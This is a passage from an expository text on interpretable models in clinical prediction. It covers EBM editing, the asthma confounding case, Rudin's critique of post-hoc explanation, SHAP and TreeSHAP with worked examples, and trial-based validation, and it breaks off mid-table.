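It is hard to say which row is right. A value of zero means that asthma makes no difference, but doctors think it makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the true figure for an asthmatic patient at home is probably above zero. The records contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home, so it can't be estimated from them. Whoever edits the term has to get the number from outside the data.

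Caruana advises keeping suspect features in the model during training and editing their terms afterwards. He considers it worse to drop the asthma column and retrain. Other columns also carry information about asthma, such as wheezing and the number of diseases, which in the 1997 list counts ten conditions, including asthma. Keeping the asthma column should put most of the effect in one visible term, whereas without it the model would shift part of the effect onto these other features, where nobody would recognise it.

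However, zeroing one graph may leave a good part of the fault in place, because boosting can split an effect between columns that carry the same information. Suppose the invented model had a second column for asthma inhalers that matched the asthma column exactly, and each had received half of the −0.25. Deleting the asthma term would raise the patient's risk to only 21.8%, because the inhaler term would still be lowering it. Any pair terms that involve asthma also need checking.

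The main tool for this work is GAM Changer, which runs in a web browser. Wang, Kale and colleagues presented a prototype in a 2021 paper of the same name. Users select part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each change. Another logs the edits, and users can undo them and write down their reasons. In the pneumonia example, deleting the asthma effect means raising the score for asthmatic patients from −0.2 to 0.

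Because the terms are centred at zero, patients without asthma also have a score, about +0.03 in the earlier example. If the editor zeroes only the asthma bar, the 86-year-old's prediction goes to 24.0%, while that of an otherwise identical patient without asthma stays at 24.6%. The editor has to zero both bars to make the two predictions equal.

GAM Changer deals with correlated features by showing which patients an edit will affect. The pneumonia model predicted that risk falls sharply after age 100. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician and three researchers raised the predicted risk for these patients to that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, and the display showed that they were disproportionately women. The display can help an editor notice unequal effects, but it doesn't remove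 the asthma effect from the wheezing term.

The same edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the test patients come from the same records that contain the fault. A correct repair of the asthma term should make the model slightly worse at predicting what happened to asthmatic patients in the 1980s. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a secondary measure and say that edited models need to be evaluated in the setting where people will use them.

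In practice, an edit depends on the judgement of the people making it. A physician on the team also edited a model, trained on 26,564 children, that predicted who would receive treatment for sepsis. The risk curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F and had several smaller dips above that. The physician could think of no physiological reason for the dips and smoothed them out, worried that the model might miss a child whose temperature fell in one and that the child might die. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said. The physician also preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have made different edits if the priorities had been reversed, as they might be in screening for prostate cancer.

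Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed more openly. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, perhaps because such people have little experience of repaying loans. Five participants thought this made sense, but two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them arguing that people should not be penalised for having no debt. Another would not change the curve without asking a finance expert. One participant preferred retraining the model to editing it by hand, and another warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

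Some kinds of editing were already routine for this group. Two participants had to remove odd patterns because American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, and an odd curve produces reasons that make no sense. Wang and colleagues say their safeguards cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias or rigging a model's predictions, and they call for guidelines on when and how to edit.

All of this assumes that someone with medical knowledge looks at the graphs. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used an EBM to predict which patients would soon return to intensive care. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, they noted that few studies of readable models in health care had involved clinicians in inspecting the models.

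### Jumps at round numbers

If treatment visibly affects risk curves, a readable model might also be useful for studying the treatment. Lengerich and colleagues explored this idea in 2025. Doctors often act when a measurement crosses a convenient number, whereas the underlying risk usually changes gradually.

Suppose that untreated risk rises in a straight line from 10% at a creatinine of 2 mg/dL to 20% at 4, and that treatment holds it at 12%. If doctors start treatment at 3.5, the observed risk climbs to 17.5%, then drops abruptly to 12%. The best place to start would be 2.4, where the untreated risk reaches 12%, so patients between 2.4 and 3.5 face unnecessary risk. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the risk curve has a hump instead of an abrupt drop. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence to a threshold. All the resulting oddities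 were either sudden jumps or reversals, where risk falls as the patient's measurement worsens.

They then looked for both shapes in real EBM curves. To test for a jump at a given point, they replaced the step with a sloping line and compared how well the two versions fitted the patients' outcomes:

T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the sloping line

A large positive T is evidence of a real jump. To find reversals, an algorithm searched for places where the slope changes from rising to falling. It excluded valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. Repeating the analysis on resampled patients showed how much each result depended on the particular sample.

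The data were the old pneumonia records and three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 stays. In the pneumonia records, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mm Hg, and patients with a creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, appeared to be safer than those with lower values. Because the MIMIC records span about three decades, they also showed how some of the curves had changed:

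| Feature | Shape of the risk curve in MIMIC | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat; much weaker in later years | Better protocols and scores that combine several measurements |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have faded; the one at 80 remains | Differences in the care of older patients |
| Sodium | Falls beyond 150 mEq/L; lower above 155 than at 145 | More water and electrolyte replacement for severe cases |
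| Creatinine | Highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then falls steeply | Continuous dialysis for the most severe cases |

The newest version of MIMIC records treatments, so the researchers could check the proposed cause for sodium and creatinine. Fluid replacement increased at about the level where the sodium curve turns down, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at a creatinine of 3 and again at 6. This is better evidence than the pneumonia project had for asthma, where the account of treatment relied on doctors' recollections.

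Still, the creatinine match is only approximate, since dialysis first increases at 3, where the range of highest risk begins. Also, some patients with very high creatinine may be on long-term dialysis and fairly stable, while a sudden rise to 4 can mean that the kidneys are failing along with other organs. The two groups would then differ in risk whatever the hospital did. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of dialysis might help patients with moderately high creatinine, but the curve can't establish that, and their own simulation allows for treatment that does harm when it starts too early.

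In the pneumonia records, risk rises quickly as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to a treatment threshold. But according to the 1997 description, the database entered every value up to 29 as zero, so the rise starts where the actual values start and may come partly from the coding. A similar rise in the oldest MIMIC data makes it less likely that the coding explains all of it.

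A curve can also jump for reasons other than treatment thresholds. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues noticed a small rise in pneumonia risk at 67 and wondered whether retirement and changes in health insurance caused it. Lengerich and colleagues accept that sparse data can produce apparent jumps, that intensive care may not represent other settings, and that only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds cause the deaths. Their study is most convincing as a way to find places where doctors should check their practice. It also strengthens Caruana's warning about asthma, because confounding by treatment evidently affects ordinary blood tests as well as a few chronic conditions.

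### Rudin's objections to explained black boxes

Caruana's examples show what a reader can find in a glass-box model, but not whether explaining a black box would reveal the same things. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes are "likely to perpetuate bad practices" and makes five objections to relying on them.

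The most quoted argument for models that can be read directly is that after-the-fact "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead of the original. An explanation must therefore differ from the black box in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that their explanation is wrong.

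Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. However, Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, report that COMPAS seems to depend on age non-linearly, and that the evidence for a separate effect of race disappears once the analysis allows for this. Race may have mattered in the linear model because it compensated for the model's poor fit on age.

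This is a strong objection to surrogate models, which are simpler models trained to imitate a complicated one. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. The ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from their income model are a surrogate when they are used to explain that model.

SHAP instead divides a prediction into an amount for each feature, and the amounts add up to the prediction. These amounts can't replace the model, but they can still be accurate, just as a class's average mark can be accurate without showing each pupil's mark. Rudin's argument shows only that exact attributions leave out information. For example, a SHAP value might attribute 0.4 of a patient's log-odds to urea nitrogen without showing how the prediction would change if the level fell from 60 to 40. A doctor could read that change from an EBM's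 curve for urea nitrogen and any pair terms that include it. Testing is needed to determine whether the attributions describe the ensemble well enough for a given purpose.

Rudin also objects that explanations can contain too little information to be useful. In her image recognition example, a heat map of the pixels that led a network to identify a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map for a transverse flute. The maps showed which pixels the network relied on but not how it used them. Attributions for tabular data are more informative because they give the direction and size of each feature's contribution. However, two models could still produce the same attributions for one patient and opposite predictions for a slightly different patient.

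Another objection concerns facts missing from the database. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to adjust for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A doctor can see that a model leaves out, say, living alone by looking at an EBM's terms or at a list of a tree ensemble's inputs. Neither shows the doctor how many points to add, and some of the effect may already be present in age or another related feature. The EBM makes the adjustment somewhat easier to think about, because the other contributions are visible on a common scale.

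Models with many inputs are also prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, which people type in by hand. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. This is a good reason to prefer models with few inputs, but EBMs often have many. An EBM trained on 130 features would need all 130 typed in, even those that a boosted ensemble would have ignored. Rudin and Carlson add that explaining a black box creates "double trouble", because its developers have to debug two models instead of one.

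Much of this evidence comes from COMPAS, which complicates the argument. Rudin writes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if the company published it, so its faults are evidence against secrecy more than against complexity. A hospital that trains its own boosted trees has the code, data and feature list, and can examine the model in ways that a defendant facing a COMPAS score cannot.

Rudin and Carlson also concede that explanations are sometimes useful, for example when they show that a network was relying on the wrong part of an image. Rudin describes a network trained on chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. A reasonably accurate explanation of the neural network might also have shown the Pittsburgh team what they needed to see, that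 asthma was lowering the predictions, but removing the effect cleanly would have been harder.

Finally, Rudin rejects the belief that readable models are less accurate, which she calls a myth. Benchmarks are needed to show how often she is right, but she gives a reason to expect readable models to be as accurate. Many datasets have a large group of models that predict about equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. Breiman's unstable but about equally accurate trees were an example. If the group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a theory and adds that the readable model may be hard to find.

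Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She accepts that the strict rule, applied too widely, could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

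Either rule would need a definition of "readable", and the two advocates tend to prefer different kinds of model. For tabular data, Rudin often uses sparsity as the measure, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once, though she also counts additive models as interpretable. One of her examples predicts rearrest from three rules about age, sex and past offences, with about the same accuracy as COMPAS. Caruana advises against selecting features before training and prefers to include every column and study the graphs. With today's default settings, the pneumonia data would produce an EBM with 184 terms, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as readable.

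## The case for explaining an accurate tree ensemble afterwards

Supporters of post-hoc explanation prefer to train the most accurate model available and then work out what it does. The usual tool for tree ensembles is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced in 2017. It builds on simpler methods that people still use.

A model with two yes/no features, fever and cough, is enough to show how each method works. Suppose half the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two symptoms are independent. The model outputs 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 0.25.

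### Permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The modeller shuffles that feature's column in the test data, so that each patient gets someone else's value, and sees how much the error rises. If the small model is always right on the original data, shuffling the fever column makes it wrong only for patients who have a cough and whose shuffled fever value differs from the true one. They make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients, so the error rate rises from 0 to 25%. The result shows that fever matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

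Partial dependence does show the direction. The modeller sets fever to "yes" for every patient, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the model's outputs, then does the same with "no". Here the averages are 0.5 and 0. For a feature such as age, repeating this at many values gives a curve that looks much like an EBM's shape function. But the 0.5 is an average of 1 for patients with a cough and 0 for those without, so the plot doesn't show the interaction between fever and cough.

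LIME explains a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights in the linear model are the explanation. LIME picks the linear model g that minimises

(error of g near this patient) + (penalty for complexity)

The model's actual output for a patient with both symptoms is 1. If all four combinations of fever and cough counted equally, the best linear fit would be −0.25 + 0.5 × fever + 0.5 × cough, which gives 0.75 for this patient. Giving more weight to similar records narrows the gap, but someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the explanation depends on that choice.

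### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced such choices with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group. In their method, SHAP, the members are a patient's feature values, and the credit is the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

Imagine that someone reveals the patient's features one at a time. Before that, the best guess at the model's output is the average, 0.25. Each feature gets credit for the change in the guess when it is revealed, and the method averages this credit over all possible orders. For the patient with both symptoms:

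| Order | Guess at each stage | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 0.25 → 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cough, then fever | 0.25 → 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The baseline and the two credits add up to the prediction: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1. With M features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

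The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. When the model has only two features, this fraction is always one half.

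Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, only this way of explaining a prediction as a sum of feature effects has all three of the following properties. The effects add up to the prediction, a missing feature has zero effect, and a feature's effect never falls when the model changes to depend on it more, which they call consistency.

Popular older methods are inconsistent, meaning they can give a feature less credit when the model depends on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two trees that use fever and cough. The first outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second is the same except that a cough always adds 10 points, so it depends more on cough. Ando Saabas's earlier method credits features in the order in which the tree splits on them. For a patient with both symptoms,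 it gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, because the second tree splits on cough first. The Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

The researchers also showed the first tree to 34 people online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above average between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This support is modest because it comes from a few people and one very simple tree.

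The uniqueness proof is a good reason to choose Shapley values over other ways of dividing up a prediction, but it doesn't show that one number per feature is what a doctor needs. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the model's output is 0, and the Shapley values are +0.125 for fever and −0.375 for cough. For a patient with both, the value for fever is +0.375. A doctor couldn't tell from either fever value alone that fever matters only when there is a cough.

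### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The pneumonia data have 46 features, so the exact formula would involve about 70 trillion sets of features. Sampling can estimate the values, but precise estimates are slow to compute. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, worked with a kidney disease dataset of 10,745 clinic visits and 333 features. They calculated that precise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their SHAP values, and more than three years for the interaction values described below.

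TreeSHAP, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, first uses the structure of the tree to calculate v(S), the expected output when some features are unknown. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the patient's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. Suppose a tree splits on fever and then on cough, and we know only that the patient has a cough. Half the weight goes to the "no fever" branch, which ends at 0. The other half goes to the cough split, where the patient's cough leads to an output of 1. The expected output is 0.5, as in the table.

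Repeating this for every set of features would still take far too long. But each endpoint of a tree depends only on the few features along the path to it, so the algorithm can treat all the sets at once. As it goes down the tree, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each endpoint, weighted by the Shapley formula. An ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the separate Shapley values, so the algorithm can process one tree at a time and add up the results.

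For T trees with up to L endpoints each, a maximum depth of D and M features, the computation needed to explain a prediction falls from the order of TL2ᴹ to TLD². For 500 trees with 64 endpoints and a depth of six, as in the income model, and the 46 pneumonia features, the first expression is about 2 × 10¹⁸ and the second about 1.2 million. In a timing test, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

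TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, without sampling error, so running it twice gives the same answer. But those values depend on how v(S) is defined. A variant that fills in unknown features from a set of background patients can give different values for the same prediction.

### Separating out the interactions

SHAP interaction values show how much of a feature's credit comes from its combination with another feature. In the small model, the joint effect for a patient with both symptoms is

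v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25

With more features, the method takes a weighted average of this difference over all sets of the remaining ones. It then gives half of the interaction to each feature in the pair. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect, here 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25:

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.25 | 0.125 |
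| Cough | 0.125 | 0.25 |

These four numbers and the baseline of 0.25 add up to 1. After purification, an EBM with a pair term that predicted the same outputs would split into the same parts, with a baseline of 0.25, 0.25 for each symptom and 0.25 for the pair, so the two approaches give the same explanation for this model.

Tree ensembles and EBMs differ when three or more features act together. An ensemble whose trees are six splits deep can learn an effect that depends on six features, whereas an EBM normally learns effects of at most two. SHAP includes the larger effect in its total but divides it among single features and pairs, so the reader doesn't see its actual form.

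Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted the risk of death over about 20 years, trained on data from 14,407 Americans examined in the early 1970s. High systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Men had a higher predicted risk than women at every age, and the gap was largest at about 60. An EBM could have represented both patterns, since each involves only two features.

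### What supporters say it offers

The main advantage of explaining an ensemble afterwards is that its predictions, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. In the 2019 paper, boosted trees predicted better than both a linear model and a neural network on all three medical datasets: the mortality data, the kidney data and records of 147,000 hospital procedures. The mortality model had 6,765 trees, too many for a person to read.

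This comparison does not include a GAM or an EBM, so it shows that boosted trees can beat linear models, but not that they beat models that learn curves. The paper's argument that trees can be *more* interpretable than linear models has the same limitation. In a simulation, the outcome depended only on age and body mass index, and both low and high values of the index could be dangerous. A linear model can't represent this U-shaped effect, so it put weight on irrelevant features that helped approximate it. The boosted trees used only the two correct features. This is a good argument against reading too much into a linear model, but it doesn't apply to an EBM, which can represent a U-shaped effect.

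SHAP can also explain a model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on the first year of the hospital procedure records to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of the error that SHAP attributed to the room 6 feature showed when the swap began.

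The same plots revealed two previously unknown problems. A temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records had affected some procedures under general anaesthesia. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had also become misleading as technology and staffing changed. An EBM's graphs would not have revealed either problem, because they stay the same when the incoming data change, but someone could monitor an EBM's errors in a similar way.

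Post-hoc tools also work on models that a hospital has already bought or put into use. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees, but LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP only need to run the model on altered records. A hospital could use them on a vendor's secret score if the vendor allowed enough queries.

Even Caruana accepts that some situations call for these tools. The slides *Explanation & Interpretability* list four:

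- The user has no access to the training data.
- Someone else trained the model and handed it over.
- The job requires a particular black-box model.
- The aim is to understand a complex pipeline from beginning to end.

Caruana recommends a glass-box model for people who have the data and are training the model themselves, especially if they will need to debug it. Most published clinical prediction studies fall into this group, so the list is a weaker concession to after-the-fact explanation than it may seem.

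### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

An early test with doctors involved anaesthesiologists working with Lee's team. According to a University of Washington account, the anaesthesiologists were not satisfied with a bare prediction: "We want to know why." *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting system, Prescience. It predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or below, and shows which features raise or lower the risk.

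The team used records of 53,126 procedures from two hospitals. One boosted model predicted before surgery whether oxygen would fall during the procedure. A second predicted, at any moment during surgery, whether oxygen would fall in the next five minutes. This second model used 3,905 features and trained on about eight million time points. The explanations were Shapley values, estimated by sampling rather than with TreeSHAP, and took less than five seconds to compute.

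Five anaesthesiologists then reviewed replayed records and estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. The researchers split the cases in half, and each doctor had help from Prescience on one half and only the records on the other, so no one judged the same case twice.

| AUC | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
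| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with Prescience's help. But they saw the predicted risk and its explanation together, so the study can't show how much the explanation contributed. A bare risk figure might have helped just as much. Even with help, the doctors did worse than Prescience alone. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The study gives no sign that the explanations helped doctors recognise the system's mistakes.

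The paper's best-known estimate is that doctors who now anticipate 15% of low-oxygen episodes could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. The 15% is an assumption, and the other figures are extrapolated from a test in which five doctors read recorded cases. Low oxygen was more common in the test than in ordinary practice, occurring in about half of the cases assessed before surgery and about a third of the moments assessed during it. The researchers called for trials during live operations.

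In the study, boosted trees were far more accurate than a linear model for the five-minute predictions, but only slightly more accurate for the predictions made before surgery, which had about 42,000 training cases.

SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in this field, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026). The review also finds that machine-learning models predict better than conventional clinical scores but remain largely unused at the bedside.

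### Would SHAP have revealed the asthma pattern?

The pneumonia example weakens the case for after-the-fact explanation less than it first appears to. A boosted ensemble trained on the same records would probably have learned that asthma lowers risk, and SHAP would then have shown a negative contribution for patients with asthma. If the ensemble subtracted the same amount for each of them, and asthma was independent of the other features, the SHAP value would equal the centred asthma term in an EBM, which was −0.25 in the earlier example. The Pittsburgh team had no tool like SHAP when it rejected its neural network.

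The operating-room study contains a real example of this kind. Partial dependence plots showed that the predicted risk of low blood oxygen rose when patients were breathing a very high concentration of oxygen. Extra oxygen seems unlikely to cause low blood oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that confounding might explain this, since the model may not have fully allowed for how ill the patients were. They also warned that a model can learn when doctors are likely to step in, so a patient with a low predicted risk may still need treatment. They hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a prediction depended on the doctors' own actions. Post-hoc tools can therefore reveal confounding by treatment in a black box, at least when the pattern is strong and someone plots the right feature.

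The 56 graphs of the pneumonia EBM are still more complete than SHAP plots, because they show everything the model can do, including its response to values that few patients have. A SHAP plot shows a dot for each patient in some dataset, and interactions can widely scatter the dots for a single feature value. Among patients with asthma, an ensemble might greatly lower the risk only for those over 80 with a normal temperature. The asthma plot would then contain a few unusually low dots, and the reader would have to work out what those patients had in common. If the dataset had no such patients, the plot would not show the pattern at all. An EBM without three-way terms could not have learned this pattern exactly, although its pair terms might have picked up part of it. As with the readmission model, though, a complete set of graphs helps only if people go through them.

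An ensemble is also harder to repair, because the effect of asthma is spread over splits in many trees and there is no single term to edit. Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from the prediction doesn't solve this. In the small model, suppose the modeller wants to remove the effect of fever for the patient with both symptoms. The prediction should become 0.5, the average output for patients with a cough. Subtracting fever's SHAP value gives 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, because half of the interaction is still credited to cough.

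Subtracting fever's main effect and the whole interaction does give 0.5, the same result as deleting the two matching terms from an EBM. This correction is not exact in a large ensemble with higher-order interactions. The modeller could instead treat asthma as unknown in every tree, or retrain without the asthma column. Either way, the model would still use what it learned from wheezing and other related features, and doctors would have no curve to redraw.

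### A typical intensive-care study

*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) follows the procedure now standard in medical research. It uses data from MIMIC-IV, the latest version of the Boston intensive-care database, on 51,598 patients who had survived their first 24 hours in the unit. The aim was to predict which of them would later die in hospital, as 10.3% did. The features were age, sex and summaries of the first day's vital signs, such as their average, lowest and last values.

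The researchers trained five models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.728 and a random forest 0.795. Three boosted-tree packages did best, with 0.798 for LightGBM, 0.801 for CatBoost and 0.803 for XGBoost. The team chose to explain the XGBoost model because its figures were the highest, but noted that it was not significantly better than CatBoost. They did not try an EBM, which Caruana recommends for people who have the data and are training the models themselves, as this team was.

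They then plotted the SHAP values in four ways. A bar chart ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values, with average respiratory rate first (0.35), age second (0.27) and the first recorded respiratory rate third (0.18). A summary plot had a row for each feature, with a dot for each patient, and so showed the direction and spread of the effects as well as their size. A dependence plot showed how the contribution of age varied with the patient's age. Waterfall charts added up the contributions for two patients.

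Karim and colleagues found the important features clinically plausible and cautioned that the contributions are not causal. But the published check covers only a small part of the model. Age is the only feature with a dependence plot, and even that plot may be incomplete, because the researchers also gave the models a column for age squared. Any cut on one column matches a cut on the other, so the trees can use either, and SHAP then divides the effect of age between them.

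Blood pressure would also have been worth plotting, which an EBM would have done automatically. About 11% of patients had no usable readings, and the team filled the gaps with the median. If those patients had an unusual risk, the plot might show a spike or dip at the median, much as the gap in the pneumonia model's heart rate curve revealed how missing values were coded. The lowest systolic pressure ranked fourth in importance, so an oddity there could affect many predictions.

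Ordinary testing revealed the clearest practical problem. When the researchers counted a patient as high-risk only if the predicted probability of death was at least 50%, XGBoost identified just 97 of the 1,068 test patients who died. Lowering the cutoff to 10% raised the share of deaths it identified from 9% to 73%, but more than three-quarters of the patients it then flagged survived. The SHAP plots would not have shown this, because they describe how the model reaches its predictions, not how often they are right.

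## The case for testing clinical models rather than reading them

An ordinary test rather than a plot showed that the intensive-care model of Karim and colleagues missed most of the deaths at the usual cutoff. Some doctors and philosophers think hospitals should judge all models as they judge drugs, by what happens to patients when doctors use them. On this view, a readable model needs that test too, and an unreadable model that passes it is good enough.

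### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Both drugs remain in use because they help patients.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the same attitude towards AI "reliabilism" and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first setting it out for medicine, in 2019. London argues that an engineer's explanation of why a bridge will bear a load deserves trust because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, so their explanations are often wrong, and the result of a careful trial is usually better supported than the theory that led to it.

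Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning. It took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, although someone had a reason to expect each to work.

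A model's curves can mislead in the same way. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk of hospital readmission. A doctor who reads this learns what the model does, but not why such patients return or what would help them. Perhaps doctors mostly order the test for patients who already worry them. An EBM's graph and a SHAP plot both have this problem, so the argument counts against readable models as well as models explained after the fact.

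It also questions the standard that critics apply to black boxes. Experienced doctors constantly adjust for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses, and often can't say exactly how. The reasons they give afterwards may not be what led to their decisions. If patients accept this from a doctor with a good record, it seems inconsistent to reject a model with a better one. And if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will get worse care.

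On this view, an explanation is worth having only if it improves care or gives people a good reason to trust a model, and a study can check whether it does. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend rigorous validation instead, both on held-out patients from the same source as the training data (internal validation) and on patients from other places (external validation).

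The developers of *OASIS +*, which uses boosted trees to predict deaths in hospital, would also hold models to the same standard as medications. They suggest randomly choosing which patients have the model's results available, and adopting the model if those patients do better. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* adds that doctors can appraise the development and testing of a black box much as they appraise a treatment trial. A doctor takes into account that a patient is older than most people in a drug trial, and can compare the patient with a model's training data in the same way.

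### Diagnosis and rationing

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also want more trials and fewer explanations, but they object only to post-hoc explanation. They say that it gives doctors "ersatz understanding", a feeling that they understand the black box when they have only a plausible story about it. Doctors may then combine this story with their own beliefs and end up further from the truth. If the model makes a mistake, an approximate account of its reasoning can also mislead investigators.

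They do not extend these criticisms to glass-box models, whose explanation is the function that makes the prediction. They also accept that complex models may have no real advantage when the data are well structured and the features meaningful, as in predictions from relatively few medical records. Much of the evidence on EBMs comes from roughly this kind of data. They give image recognition and genetic analysis as their main examples of tasks that may need a black box.

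Babic and colleagues put accuracy first for diagnosis and treatment, but for some other decisions they would prefer a glass-box model even if it were less accurate. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one. Patients who miss out have a claim to know the rules and to know that the hospital fixed them in advance. A trial can show that a rule saves the most lives on average, but not that it is fair.

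The pneumonia model belongs partly to both groups. Deciding whether a patient can safely recover at home is a clinical judgement, but when beds are short it is also rationing. Many risk scores probably have this double use, so under this distinction glass-box models may be needed more often than it first appears.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. A doctor could enter a higher creatinine value for a patient and watch the predicted risk. This works with any model that runs quickly and provides information that a single set of SHAP values does not, but only about the changes that someone thinks to try.

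### What a test can miss

The asthma pattern is the main objection to relying on tests. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die under usual care, which for them is prompt and aggressive, and 15% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, which matches the death rate in the held-out data, so it passes the test. External validation doesn't reveal the problem either if doctors at the other hospitals also treat asthmatic patients aggressively. The problem would appear only when someone used the model to send these patients home.

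A prospective trial might expose the fault, because doctors would act on the model's predictions and change the care they give. Suppose researchers assign 2,000 patients to usual care and 2,000 to care guided by the model, and 200 in each group have asthma. Because of the model's predictions, doctors send half of the asthmatic patients in the second group home. The model's advice is good for everyone else, and mortality falls from 11% to 10%.

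| Deaths | Usual care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
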